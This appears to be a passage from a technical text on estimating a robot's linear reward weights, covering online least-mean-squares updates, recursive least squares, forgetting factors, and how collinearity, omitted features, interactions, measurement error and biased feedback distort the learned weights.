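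This is the online update with α = 1/17. Every input is ±1, so ‖φ‖² is always 17, and each step makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the latest pattern exactly. Widrow and Hoff had previously thought of adaptation as measuring the slope of the mean squared error by nudging each weight up and down and averaging over many samples. They noticed that the slope for a single pattern is −2 times the error times the input, so it can be calculated instead of measured, and the machine only has to store its weights.

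Widrow and Hoff wrote that "the slower the adaptation, the more precise it is." They measured the loss of precision by the *misadjustment*, the percentage by which the mean squared error exceeds that of the best fixed weights. By their formula, correcting each error in full produced a misadjustment of 50% and a time constant of about 17 patterns. Correcting only half of each error would halve the misadjustment and double the time constant.

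Another of their experiments measured how much training on few patterns increases errors. They made 100 noisy 3 × 3 patterns of the letters X, T, C and J. The best weights for the whole set misclassified 12. They then trained Adaline on ten patterns drawn at random, going over them slowly until the weights settled, and tested it on all 100. Four trials gave 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors, on average 91.5% more than the best weights. Their theory predicted an increase equal to the number of weights divided by the number of training patterns, here 10/10 or 100%. Four trials are not many, and the individual increases ranged from 58% to 133%. According to the formula, a learner needs about five observations per weight to stay within 20% of the best achievable error.

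### The same rule in animal conditioning

In the late 1960s psychologists were trying to explain why pairing a signal with an outcome does not always teach an animal to associate them. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe the main puzzle, which Leon Kamin called blocking. An animal first learns that a light signals a shock. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, followed by the same shock, but the animal learns little about the tone however many times this is repeated. Kamin suspected that animals learn only from outcomes that surprise them, and that this animal already expected the shock after seeing the light.

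Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned this idea into an equation. Each stimulus has an associative strength, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes in proportion to the error, which is the difference between the outcome and this sum. This is the online update if φ has a 1 for each stimulus present and a 0 for the others. When the light already fully predicts the shock, the error is zero, so the tone gains no associative strength.

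Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning matches the Widrow-Hoff rule. Their 1987 paper, *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, calls the two "nearly identical". One small difference is that the Rescorla-Wagner model gives each stimulus its own learning rate, which depends on how noticeable the stimulus is. The model also treats a trial as a single event, so it does not represent the interval between the signal and the outcome. Sutton and Barto's new model addressed this by adding the discounted prediction for the next moment to the reward before computing the error. This temporal-difference rule estimates a discounted sum of future rewards, so its weights describe the return rather than the reward function.

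When the data can't separate two features, the update finds the weights closest to its starting point among all those that fit the data. If every trip has exactly one parcel and one carpet, the rewards determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. Each error changes both weights by the same amount, so from a start at (0, 0) the robot would settle near (0.5, 0.5) and count crossing a carpet as a benefit. A different start would give a different carpet weight, so the learned weight isn't evidence about carpets. In conditioning experiments, animals trained on a light and a tone together also learn part of the association for each, with a larger part for the more noticeable stimulus.

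People seem to learn some weights in this way too. Siegel and Allan describe a 1988 study by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower, in which participants diagnosed imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, yet participants who saw that symptom chose the rare disease more often. A small network trained with the online update made the same error. This error is natural for a rule that credits each feature only with what the other features leave unexplained. Regression weights have the same interpretation. The carpet weight, for example, is the effect of one more carpet with the number of parcels held fixed, which can differ greatly from the average reward of trips that cross a carpet.

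### Constant and decreasing steps

With a constant step size, the weights never settle, because even at w* each new reward contains noise and the update responds to it. Suppose the robot keeps making its four kinds of trip in random order, and each reward has fresh noise of variance 0.0433, the estimate from the four original trips. With α = 0.25, the weights eventually fluctuate around the true values with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.09. With α = 0.05, both standard deviations are about 0.03. When α is small, the variance of each weight is roughly ασ²/2, so it falls in proportion to the step size, but more data at the same α will not lower it further.

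Smaller steps take longer to arrive. The expected error in the weights shrinks by the matrix I − αH at each observation, so its speed depends on the direction. For the robot's four kinds of trip,

H = ΦᵀΦ/4 = [[1.5, 0.75], [0.75, 0.75]],

which has eigenvalues of 1.96 and 0.29. The large one belongs to the direction in which both weights rise together, which changes the predicted reward of every trip the same way. The small one belongs to the direction in which the parcel weight rises and the carpet weight falls, so that the effects partly cancel on trips with both. With α = 0.25, the expected error halves after about one trip in the first direction and after nine in the second. With α = 0.05, the second takes 48. From a start at zero, most of the way to (2, −1) lies in the slow direction, which is why the carpet weight took so long to become negative.

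The error shrinks much more slowly when the features have very different scales. Suppose the designer records carpets in metres, with ten metres to a carpet. The squared length of trip 4's feature vector rises from 5 to 104, and the safe limit on α falls from 0.4 to 0.019. The eigenvalues of H are now 75.8 and 0.74, a ratio of 102 instead of 7. With α at the same fraction of its limit, halving the error in the slow direction takes 77 trips instead of nine. Rescaling the features first helps, as it does with ridge regression. Dividing each step by ‖φ‖² also helps, since no single observation can then overshoot its mirror point, but the error in the slow direction still shrinks slowly.

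Decreasing steps remove the noise floor, as Robbins and Monro proved, but convergence can be extremely slow if the steps are badly scaled. With steps of c/n, the expected error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ shrinks like n^(−cμ). For the robot's original features and c = 1, the error in the slow direction shrinks like n^(−0.29), so reducing it tenfold takes about 3,100 times as many trips. The variance of the estimate falls at the best rate, 1/n, only if cμ is more than one half in every direction. A designer rarely knows the smallest eigenvalue of H in advance, and choosing a large c to be safe makes the first updates erratic.

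### Averaging the iterates

David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak with Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, proposed a method that avoids choosing c. It takes longer steps, which shrink more slowly than 1/n, and reports the average of all the weights visited so far. The longer steps quickly reduce the influence of the starting point, and averaging smooths out the noise they introduce. For linear regression with equal noise variances, the covariance of the average approaches σ²H⁻¹/n, which is also the large-sample covariance of least squares. Processing the observations one at a time therefore loses no accuracy in the long run.

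*Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (Bach and Moulines, 2013) showed that the steps need not shrink for squared error. With a constant step α, the weights keep fluctuating, but their long-run average is exactly w* because the gradient is linear in w. For other losses, such as the one used in logistic regression, the average settles slightly away from the best weights, typically at a distance proportional to α². The same can happen with the robust losses used for heavy-tailed noise.

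Their theorem concerns the excess prediction error, which is half the expected squared error minus its minimum. If no feature vector has a squared length above R², and α = 1/(4R²), then after n independent observations the excess is on average at most

(2/n)(σ√d + R‖w₀ − w*‖)²,

where w₀ is the starting point. Any constant α below 1/R² gives a similar bound. Earlier guarantees for averaged gradient descent were of two kinds. If every eigenvalue of H is at least μ > 0, a condition called *strong convexity*, the excess falls like 1/(μn), which means little when μ is tiny, as it often is with many correlated features. Without that condition the guarantee was only 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement needed a hundred times as much data. The new bound falls like 1/n and does not contain μ. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on n, or on the noise term σ²d/n except by a constant factor.

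For the robot, R² is 5 and the recommended step size is 0.05. With a noise variance of 0.0433 and a start at zero, the bound is 56/n, which falls below the starting excess of 1.9 only after about 30 trips. Nearly all of the 56 comes from the distance to the starting point rather than from noise. This is a weakness of averaging, because the average includes the early, poor weights. After the robot's first pass, the average of the four weight vectors is (0.84, 0.01), which is further from the true weights than the last vector is. People often discard the early iterates before averaging.

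The bound is also weaker for the weights than for the predictions. The excess error is ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), so in a direction where H has an eigenvalue near zero, the weights can be far off while the predictions are nearly perfect. Converting the bound to one on the squared distance from w* requires dividing by μ, which brings back the dependence on the smallest eigenvalue. Estimating the carpet penalty, rather than only predicting rewards for familiar trips, therefore still requires data that vary in every direction.

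Random order matters too. If the robot repeatedly goes through its four recorded trips in the same order with α = 0.25, each pass eventually ends at (2.107, −1.090). Averaging the weights over a whole pass gives (2.107, −1.084), which still differs from the batch answer of (2.067, −1.067) because the weights are no longer independent of the trip that comes next. Shuffling the trips or taking smaller steps reduces the gap. With α = 0.05, each pass ends at (2.070, −1.072). Sampling some observations more often than others is another option, but *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) reports limited gains when noise is the main source of error.

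An average is hard to use without a standard error. Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision Making via Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review three ways to estimate one from the gradient steps. The first estimates H and the noise during the updates and plugs them into the formula for the limiting covariance. The second groups the iterates into batches and measures how much the batch averages vary, but it tends to underestimate the variance because neighbouring batches are correlated. The third runs many copies of the update with randomly perturbed gradients and measures their spread. Chen and colleagues use the first in a system that updates its reward model after every decision, and they reweight the gradients because the system's choices determine which rewards it observes. Their method stores a matrix with about d² entries. For a linear reward, this removes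 the main advantage of the online update, since a learner with room for such a matrix can compute the least-squares weights exactly. The method is more attractive for nonlinear reward models, where no exact formula for the weights exists.

### Recursive least squares

In the 1820s, Gauss worked out how to correct a least-squares solution when one more observation arrives. Few people noticed until Robin Plackett rediscovered the result in 1950. The method, *recursive least squares*, keeps the current weights and the matrix P = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which the previous section used to calculate standard errors.

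A new observation with features φ and reward r adds φφᵀ to ΦᵀΦ. Inverting the new matrix from scratch would take on the order of d³ operations, but the inverse of a matrix plus a single product φφᵀ has a simple form:

(ΦᵀΦ + φφᵀ)⁻¹ = P − PφφᵀP/(1 + φᵀPφ).

To find the new weights, note that the old ones satisfy ΦᵀΦw = Φᵀr. The right-hand side of the new normal equations is therefore ΦᵀΦw + rφ, which equals (ΦᵀΦ + φφᵀ)w + (r − wᵀφ)φ. Multiplying by the new inverse leaves the old weights plus a correction. The complete method is

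k = Pφ/(1 + φᵀPφ)
w ← w + k(r − wᵀφ)
P ← P − kφᵀP.

The *gain* vector k replaces αφ in the online update. It equals the new P times φ, so recursive least squares is the online update with the matrix P as its step size. P shrinks as data accumulate, fastest in the directions the data have covered.

The robot's first two trips determine both weights exactly, w = (2.2, −0.9), and P is the identity matrix. For trip 3, φᵀPφ is 2 and the gain is (1/3, 1/3). The predicted reward is 1.3 and the observed one 0.8, so the error of −0.5 moves the weights to (2.033, −1.067), and

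P = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]].

For trip 4, Pφ is (1, 0) and the gain is (1/3, 0). The prediction is 3.0, the error is 0.1, and the weights become (2.067, −1.067). These weights match the batch solution, and P now equals the matrix that gave the batch standard errors.

The carpet weight did not change on trip 4, although the robot crossed a carpet. A reward above the prediction suggests that one or both weights are too low. But trip 3 had linked the two estimates, so if the parcel weight is higher than its estimate, the carpet weight is probably lower than its own. For these features, the two effects on the carpet weight cancel exactly. The online update does not track such links, and on the same trip it raised the carpet weight half as much as the parcel weight.

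ΦᵀΦ has no inverse until there are d linearly independent observations, so the method needs a starting value for P. Starting with P = I/λ and zero weights is equivalent to ridge regression with penalty λ. With λ = 0.0433, the four trips give weights of (2.02, −1.01), the same as the earlier ridge weights.

Recursive least squares is a special case of Rudolf Kalman's 1960 filter for tracking a moving system, in which the hidden state, here the weights, never changes. If the learner's belief about the weights is a Gaussian distribution with mean w and covariance σ²P, Bayes' rule gives the recursive least-squares update, with the new w and σ²P as the mean and covariance of the new belief. Before a trip, the variance of the predicted reward due to uncertainty about the weights is σ²φᵀPφ, and the variance due to noise is σ². The gain depends on the ratio of these variances, so the learner attributes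 more of a surprise to the weights, and less to noise, when the weights are more uncertain.

With d features, maintaining the covariance matrix P takes d² operations per step and storage for d² numbers, where the online update needs d of each. This is trivial with 64 features. With a million features, P has a trillion entries and needs eight terabytes in double precision, while the weights fit in eight megabytes. Rounding errors can also build up in P until it is no longer a valid covariance matrix, so careful implementations store and update a square root of it instead.

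### A reward that drifts

So far the true weights have stayed fixed. Suppose that after 100 trips the building replaces its carpets with something that doesn't stain, and the true carpet weight goes from −1 to 0. Recursive least squares gives all trips equal influence. After another 100 trips with the same mix of parcels and carpets, its estimate will be about −0.5, which was never correct.

The usual remedy is a *forgetting factor* β, slightly below 1. The learner minimises

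Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ(rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²,

so that each observation counts a little less with every new one. Two small changes to the recursion achieve this. The 1 in the denominator of the gain becomes β, and the learner divides the new P by β after each step. With β = 0.95, the expected carpet weight is about −0.36 after 20 trips under the new conditions and −0.08 after 50.

Forgetting old rewards limits how accurate the estimate can become. With β = 0.95, it is only as accurate as ordinary least squares on 39 trips, however long the robot works. In general the equivalent number of trips is (1 + β)/(1 − β), so β = 0.99 corresponds to 199 trips but adapts about five times as slowly. The online update with a constant step size makes the same trade-off between accuracy and speed of adaptation without modification, because the influence of old rewards on its weights also fades exponentially. However, the influence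 fades at a different rate in each direction, and the designer can't choose those rates separately. Steps of 1/n are a poor choice here, because after a thousand trips they are too small to follow any change.

A forgetting factor can also discard old information when no new information has replaced it. If the robot works for 100 trips on a floor without carpets, β = 0.95 reduces the influence of its earlier carpet data by a factor of about 170. When it next crosses a carpet, a single noisy score can largely determine the carpet weight. With a Kalman filter, the designer instead assumes that the weights take a small random step between trips and adds the covariance of that step to σ²P each time. Uncertainty about an unused feature then grows linearly instead of exponentially, and the designer can let some weights drift faster than others.

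All of these methods follow changes in the scores, whatever causes them. If a trainer gradually becomes stricter about carpets, the estimated penalty for carpets will rise, even if the building's manager objects to carpets no more than before.

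## What least squares recovers when the features are wrong

All the results so far assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If the designer has left out a feature that affects the reward, least squares still produces a weight for each of the others, often with a small standard error. These weights give the best squared-error fit to the observed rewards using the included features, but they usually differ from the weights in the true reward, which the designer wanted. Even with the right features, the weights can be misleading if the features never vary separately in the data.

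### Features that always move together

Suppose the robot crosses one carpet for every parcel it delivers. Its feature vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and with true weights of (2, −1) every reward equals the number of parcels. The weights (0, 1) and (100, −99) fit these rewards just as well. The design matrix Φ has only one linearly independent column, so its *rank* is 1. Because there are two weights to find, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse and the normal equations have infinitely many solutions.

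Let v be any vector with Φv = 0, such as (1, −1) here. Adding v to the weights changes no prediction for the observed trips, but it changes the predicted reward of a new trip with features c by cᵀv. The data therefore determine that reward only if cᵀv = 0 for every such v, which is true exactly when c is a weighted sum of the observed feature vectors. For example, the robot's data fix the reward of a trip with three parcels and three carpets at 3. For one parcel across three carpets, the three weight vectors above predict −1, 3 and −197, and more trips of the old kind cannot distinguish them.

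Much software returns an answer anyway, commonly the shortest weight vector that fits, which here is (0.5, 0.5). The online update reaches the same weights when it starts at zero, and ridge regression approaches them as its penalty goes to zero. The shortest vector depends on the units. If the designer records each carpet as ten metres, it gives a parcel a value of 0.01 and a carpet a value of 0.99.

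*The Truth about Linear Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) lists three remedies: collect data in which the features vary separately, drop one of them, or add a further criterion such as a preference for small weights. Shalizi adds that it usually doesn't matter which feature one drops. This is right for predictions as long as the features continue to vary together, but the choice can matter a great deal for a reward function. Dropping the carpet feature gives a robot that is indifferent to carpets, while dropping the parcel feature gives one that seeks carpets out.

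Checking the rank reveals an exact tie, but near-ties are more common. Suppose that 98 of 100 trips have one parcel and one carpet, one trip has only a parcel, and one has only a carpet. Then

ΦᵀΦ = [[99, 98], [98, 99]].

With a noise variance of 0.0433, the sum w₁ + w₂ has a standard error of 0.02, but each weight has a standard error of 0.15, about the same as after the original four trips. In general, the variance of an estimated weight is σ² divided by the sum of squares that remains in its feature column after regressing that column on the others. The parcel column has a sum of squares of 99, of which only 1.99 remains. Another 10,000 trips with one parcel and one carpet would leave the standard error of each weight at 0.15. Ten more trips across a carpet without a parcel would reduce it to 0.06.

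A ridge penalty hides the problem. Ridge regression multiplies the component of the least-squares estimate along each eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ by s/(s + λ), where s is the eigenvalue. Here s is 197 for the direction in which both weights rise and 1 for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. With λ = 1, ridge regression therefore shrinks the sum of the weights by half a percent and their difference by half, and the expected estimate is (1.25, −0.25). Predictions for the usual trips hardly change, but the carpet penalty shrinks by three-quarters.

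### The best linear fit

Now suppose that no choice of weights reproduces the true reward function. This is *misspecification*. Let μ(φ) be the mean reward over all situations with features φ. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, showed that least squares still converges in this case. The argument starts by dividing both sides of the normal equations by n, which turns the sums into averages. As independent observations accumulate, (1/n)ΦᵀΦ approaches H, the mean of φφᵀ, and (1/n)Φᵀr approaches E[φμ(φ)]. The estimate therefore approaches

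w* = H⁻¹E[φμ(φ)].

These weights minimise E[(μ(φ) − wᵀφ)²], so they give the best linear fit to the true mean rewards when each situation is counted as often as it occurs in the data.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split each reward accordingly:

r = w*ᵀφ + m(φ) + ε,

where m(φ) = μ(φ) − w*ᵀφ is the misfit and ε is the noise. More data reduce the influence of ε on the weights. They do nothing about m.

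White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked the same question about maximum likelihood in general: does the estimate converge when the true distribution lies outside the model, and does the limit mean anything? Peter Huber had proved convergence under broad conditions in 1967. White emphasised an interpretation of the limit that uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true density g and the model's density f:

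D(g‖f) = E[log(g(r)/f(r))],

where the average is over rewards drawn from g. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives a short derivation. With enough data, the average log-likelihood approaches E[log f(r)], which equals E[log g(r)] − D(g‖f). The first term does not depend on the model's parameters, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence.

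The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means μ(φ) and wᵀφ is (μ(φ) − wᵀφ)²/(2σ²). Averaging this over situations gives the least-squares criterion again, so w* also minimizes the average divergence. If the learner estimates the noise variance as well, its estimate approaches σ² + E[m(φ)²], because the Gaussian model can account for the misfit m(φ) only as extra noise.

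The misfit is not like noise, however, because it depends on the features, and this can make the usual standard errors wrong. White's formula for the covariance of the estimate around w* is

H⁻¹ E[(r − w*ᵀφ)² φφᵀ] H⁻¹ / n.

Replacing the expectations with averages and the errors with residuals gives the *sandwich estimator*. Buja and colleagues applied it to data on homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. The weight on industrial building use was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula and only 1.5 by the sandwich. Sandwich standard errors measure the estimate's typical distance from w*, so even when they are accurate, a designer's estimate can be far from the true weights.

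Because w* is an average over situations, it generally changes when the mix of situations changes. Buja and colleagues prove that the best-fitting weights depend on the distribution of the features if and only if μ is not linear. Shalizi gives an example in which the response is √x plus a little noise. The best slope is 0.80 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.32 if x is spread evenly between 2 and 3. Two researchers with the same features and the same true reward function can therefore correctly report different weights if their data come from different situations. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression parameter well specified if it stays the same for every distribution of the features.

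A line can fit the data well overall and still approximate the true function poorly. When Shalizi pooled the samples from those two ranges with a third, centred on 0.5, the fitted line explained 96% of the variance, more than the line fitted to any single sample, but it was not a good approximation in any particular range. Nearly any smooth function looks straight over a narrow range, so a designer who has seen only short trips may have no sign that the reward is nonlinear over longer ones.

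### An omitted feature

Suppose that in the noiseless version of the robot's four trips, the robot also broke a vase on trip 4, which is worth −5, and the learner has no feature for vases. The rewards are now 2, −1, 1 and −2, so Φᵀr = (−1, −2) and the least-squares weights are (0.33, −1). The carpet weight is exactly right, but the parcel weight is only a sixth of its true value of 2.

To derive the bias in general, let z be the column of the omitted feature and v its weight. Without noise, the rewards are Φw + vz, and substituting them into the least-squares formula gives

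ŵ = w + v(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀz.

The vector (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀz contains the least-squares weights for predicting the omitted feature from the included ones. For the vase it is (1/3, 0), so the bias is −5 × (1/3, 0) = (−1.67, 0). The carpet weight is 0 because the number of carpets adds nothing to the prediction of a broken vase once the number of parcels is included. The robot crossed a carpet on the trip when it broke the vase, but it also crossed one on trips 2 and 3 without breaking anything.

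Omitting a feature doesn't bias the other weights if the included features don't help predict it. Suppose the robot breaks a vase on a quarter of its trips, whatever it carries and wherever it goes. With an intercept in the model, the intercept absorbs the average loss of 1.25, and the other weights approach (2, −1). Without one, they approach (1.58, −1.83), because the model can then account for the loss only through the parcel and carpet features.

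Repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the robot makes each of the original trips 100 times and breaks a vase every time it makes trip 4, the weights stay at (0.33, −1). The usual standard error of the parcel weight falls to 0.08, which puts the true value of 2 twenty standard errors away. Changing the mix of trips changes the weights. If trip 4 is k times as common as each of the others, the parcel weight is

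(2 − k)/(1 + 2k),

which is 0.75 at k = 0.5 and zero at k = 2. Beyond that, deliveries have a negative weight.

Adding a feature for broken vases gives the correct weights, (2, −1, −5). But only trip 4 has a broken vase, so the vase weight can fit that trip's reward exactly, whatever it is. The parcel and carpet weights therefore depend only on the other three trips, and any noise in trip 4's reward is added directly to the vase weight.

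The weights can also change while the mix of included features stays the same. Shalizi simulated a response y that is the sum of two standard normal features, x and z, plus a little noise, and then regressed y on x alone. When x and z had a correlation of 0.1, the slope in a sample of 100 was 1.2. When the correlation was −0.1, it was 0.79. (The bias formula gives 1.1 and 0.9, and the differences are sampling error.) x and z each had the same distribution and the same effect on y in both cases. Only their correlation had changed, and someone who never measured z could not have observed that directly. With both features in the regression, all the weights were close to 1.

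### Interactions

A designer can include every relevant feature and still have the wrong model. Suppose the manager wants the robot to leave exactly one of two doors open, for fresh air without a draught. The reward is 1 if exactly one door is open and 0 otherwise. Let the features φ₁ and φ₂ each be 1 if the corresponding door is open and 0 if it is closed.

| Door 1 (φ₁) | Door 2 (φ₂) | Reward | Best linear fit | Fit with φ₁φ₂ added |
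|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, least squares gives an intercept of 0.5 and a weight of zero for each door. Opening door 1 raises the reward by 1 when door 2 is closed and lowers it by 1 when door 2 is open. These effects average to zero, even though the manager cares about the doors.

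The zero weights depend as much on the mix of cases as on the reward. If the robot never leaves both doors open, φ₁ + φ₂ fits the remaining three cases exactly, giving each door a weight of +1. If it never leaves both closed, the exact fit is 2 − φ₁ − φ₂, giving each door a weight of −1. Testing either fit on its own data would reveal no error, but its prediction would be off by 2 in the missing case.

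The remedy is to add the product φ₁φ₂ as a third feature. The reward is then exactly φ₁ + φ₂ − 2φ₁φ₂, which is still linear in the weights, so nothing in the estimation method has to change. But the data must include all four cases. If both doors are never open together, the product column is all zeros and its weight is not identifiable. The number of possible products also grows quickly. With 64 features there are 2,016 pairs, so a designer needs some idea of which ones matter. Lecture slides from Tulane University give an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent balances a pole. A high angular velocity can be good or bad depending on the angle of the pole, so a weighted sum that treats the two as separate features can't represent its value. (Learning the features themselves is another option, which a later section takes up.)

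### Features measured with error

Noise in the rewards averages out, but noise in the features does not. Suppose there is one feature with true value u, and r = wu + ε. The learner records x = u + e, where the measurement error e has mean zero and variance s² and is independent of everything else. Least squares without an intercept approaches

E[xr]/E[x²] = w · E[u²]/(E[u²] + s²).

The errors cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, where they are squared, so the fraction is less than 1 and the estimated weight shrinks towards zero. With an intercept, the variance of u replaces E[u²]. If the measurement error has the same variance as the feature, the estimated weight is half the true weight, however much data there is.

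With several features, let S be the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. The weights then approach

(H + S)⁻¹Hw.

This resembles ridge regression with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of observations, so more data never outweigh it. Suppose the delivery robot counts its parcels correctly but detects carpets from the vibration of its wheels, with an error variance of 0.25. Over its four kinds of trip, the weights approach (1.8, −0.6) instead of (2, −1). The carpet weight has shrunk by 40%. The parcel weight is also too low, because parcels and carpets tend to occur together and the parcel weight absorbs part of the penalty missing from the carpet weight. Shrinkage is guaranteed only when there is a single feature. If carpets were worth +1, for example, the parcel weight would be too high, at 2.2.

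Shalizi argues that measurement error is not a problem if the learner will only ever have the noisy feature, because the regression on that feature is still the best linear predictor and the connection to the true feature is irrelevant. This applies if the robot only predicts the scores of trips measured in the same way, but not if it uses the weights to plan routes on an accurate floor plan. Carrying one parcel across three carpets has a true reward of −1, but the estimated weights predict 0, so the robot would have no reason to avoid the trip.

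If S is known, the designer can subtract it from (1/n)ΦᵀΦ before solving for the weights. Shalizi calls the assumptions behind such corrections "hopelessly demanding", because they require well-behaved errors of known variance. These assumptions are sometimes realistic for a sensor. For example, the designer could send the robot over the same route many times to estimate directly how much its carpet count varies. Estimating the error variance is much harder when the feature is someone's income or state of mind.

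Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a modern version of the problem. Their learner can't observe the state of the environment, so it computes its features from an estimate of the state made with an imperfect learned model. It learns from comparisons between trajectories rather than numerical rewards. Their bound on the error in the reward weights has three parts, which closely match the sources of error in least squares. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second comes from the imperfect model and remains even with unlimited comparisons. The third is the bias from a ridge-like penalty, which they add because the features may be nearly collinear.

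### Systematic errors in the rewards

If the errors in the rewards have means b = (b₁, …, bₙ), the expected weights are w + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀb, as shown in the section on maximum likelihood. This is the omitted-feature formula with b in place of vz. Least squares therefore gives the same weights whether a trainer takes 5 off the score for trip 4 out of irritation or because the robot broke a vase.

Any such bias splits into two parts,

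b = Φa + e, with Φᵀe = 0.

The part that is linear in the features, Φa, is absorbed into the weights, which become w + a, and the remainder e stays in the residuals. When only observation i has a bias, its residual contains a fraction 1 − hᵢ of that bias, where hᵢ is the leverage. Trip 4 has a leverage of 2/3, so the loss of 5 leaves a residual of only −1.67 there. Unusual trips provide the most information about the weights, but their high leverage also means that their residuals contain the smallest fraction of their own errors.

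Many common scoring habits change the rewards in a way that is partly linear in the features, and least squares absorbs that part into the weights. If the trainer's scale stops at 2, trip 4 scores 2 instead of 3, and the parcel weight falls to 1.67. If the trainer reports only half of every true reward, both weights halve and the residuals show no misfit.

A trainer can also be sincere and consistent but mistaken about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré model such feedback as linear in the features the evaluator *believes* are present. If ψ is the believed feature vector, the feedback is wᵀψ and its bias is wᵀ(ψ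 − φ).

Suppose that the robot's trainer sees only one of the two parcels on trip 4, because one is behind the other. The rewards are 2, −1, 1 and 1. Regressing them on the true features gives the weights (1.33, −1). If the learner knows what the trainer saw, it can remove this bias by using (1, 1) as the features of trip 4, and the regression then gives exactly (2, −1).

Lang and Forré prove that a learner given the believed features can infer the true value of every trajectory if each true feature vector is a weighted sum of believed ones. This is the rank condition from the start of this section, with beliefs in place of observations. It fails for a trainer who never notices carpets, because that trainer's feedback contains no information about the carpet weight. The condition is hard to use in practice because nobody has an explicit list of the features in another person's head. Lang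 and Forré suggest approximating them with the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the suggestion.

### What diagnostics can detect

Some of these failures leave traces in the data, and others leave none. The table assumes enough data for sampling error not to matter.

| Failure | Residual plots and lack-of-fit tests | Held-out data with the same mix of situations | Data with a different mix |
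|---|---|---|---|
| Two features always move together | No | No | Yes, if the features separate |
| Omitted feature whose mean is a curved function of the included ones | Yes | Only by comparison with a known noise level or a richer model | Yes |
| Omitted feature whose mean is linear in the included ones | Usually not | No | Only if that relation changes |
| Interaction | Yes, if one examines the features jointly | Only by comparison with a known noise level or a richer model | Yes |
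| Measurement error, with normal features and errors | No | No | Yes, if the spread of the true feature changes |
| Reward bias that is linear in the features | No | No | No |

Shalizi considers residual checks much more important than testing whether each weight differs from zero. The residuals of a least-squares fit are perpendicular to every feature column, so a plot of residuals against a feature can't show an overall linear trend. The signs to look for are curves, clusters and uneven spread. Even when the features are wrong, these signs may not appear in plots against one feature at a time. In the door example, the residuals are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and they average zero for each position of either door, so the pattern appears only when both doors are considered together.

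A *lack-of-fit test* uses repeated observations of the same situation. The spread among repeats estimates the noise alone, so the test can compare it with the distance between each situation's average reward and the fitted value. With m distinct situations, nᵢ observations of situation i and an average reward r̄ᵢ there, the statistic is

F = [Σᵢ nᵢ(r̄ᵢ − ŵᵀφᵢ)²/(m − d)] / [SS/(n − m)],

where SS is the sum of squared differences between rewards and their situation's average. Suppose that the robot makes each of its four trips 25 times, breaks a vase whenever it makes trip 4, and receives rewards with a noise variance of 0.0433. Then F is about 2,400, and anything above 3.1 would be significant at the 5% level. But the test does not locate the fault. The residuals are equally consistent with a loss of 5 on trip 4 and with scores that are 1.67 too high on trips 1 and 3 and 1.67 too low on trip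 4. These two biases differ by a vector of the form Φa, which never reaches the residuals.

When there are no repeats, one can test whether the residuals are related to other functions of the features, such as squares and products. *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, a set of University of Hong Kong lecture notes, explains that many specification tests work this way and differ mainly in the functions they use. White's 1981 test compares ordinary least squares with a weighted version that emphasises regions where the linear fit is poor. If the true function is linear, both versions estimate the same weights. In the broken-vase example, halving the influence of trip 4 moves the parcel weight from 0.33 to 0.75.

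Held-out data are good at detecting overfitting but can miss misspecification. In the door example, the constant prediction of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25 on both the original data and any new data with the same mix, so comparing the two errors doesn't reveal the misfit. The designer can see it after adding the product feature, which reduces the error to zero, or if they already know that the rewards contain little noise. If the robot will face a different mix of situations, the designer can weight each observation by how much more common its situation will be. Notes from Carnegie Mellon recommend this when there are nonlinearities or omitted variables. Weighting gives the best linear fit for the new mix, but it doesn't recover the true reward function and can't help with situations missing from the data.

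Some failures leave no trace in the data because the model can satisfy every assumption it makes. In Shalizi's simulation with a correlation of 0.1, the distribution of y for a given x is exactly normal, with a mean of 1.1x and a constant variance of 1. The model describes y given x correctly, so no test on x and y can find a fault. If the correlation then changes to −0.1, using the old slope raises the mean squared error from 1.00 to 1.04, a small increase compared with the sampling error of about 0.14 in a sample of 100. The broken vase would be easier to notice. Even if the chance of breaking one rose in proportion to the number of parcels, making the mean reward exactly linear, a loss of 5 on a few trips would stand out as a group of outliers.

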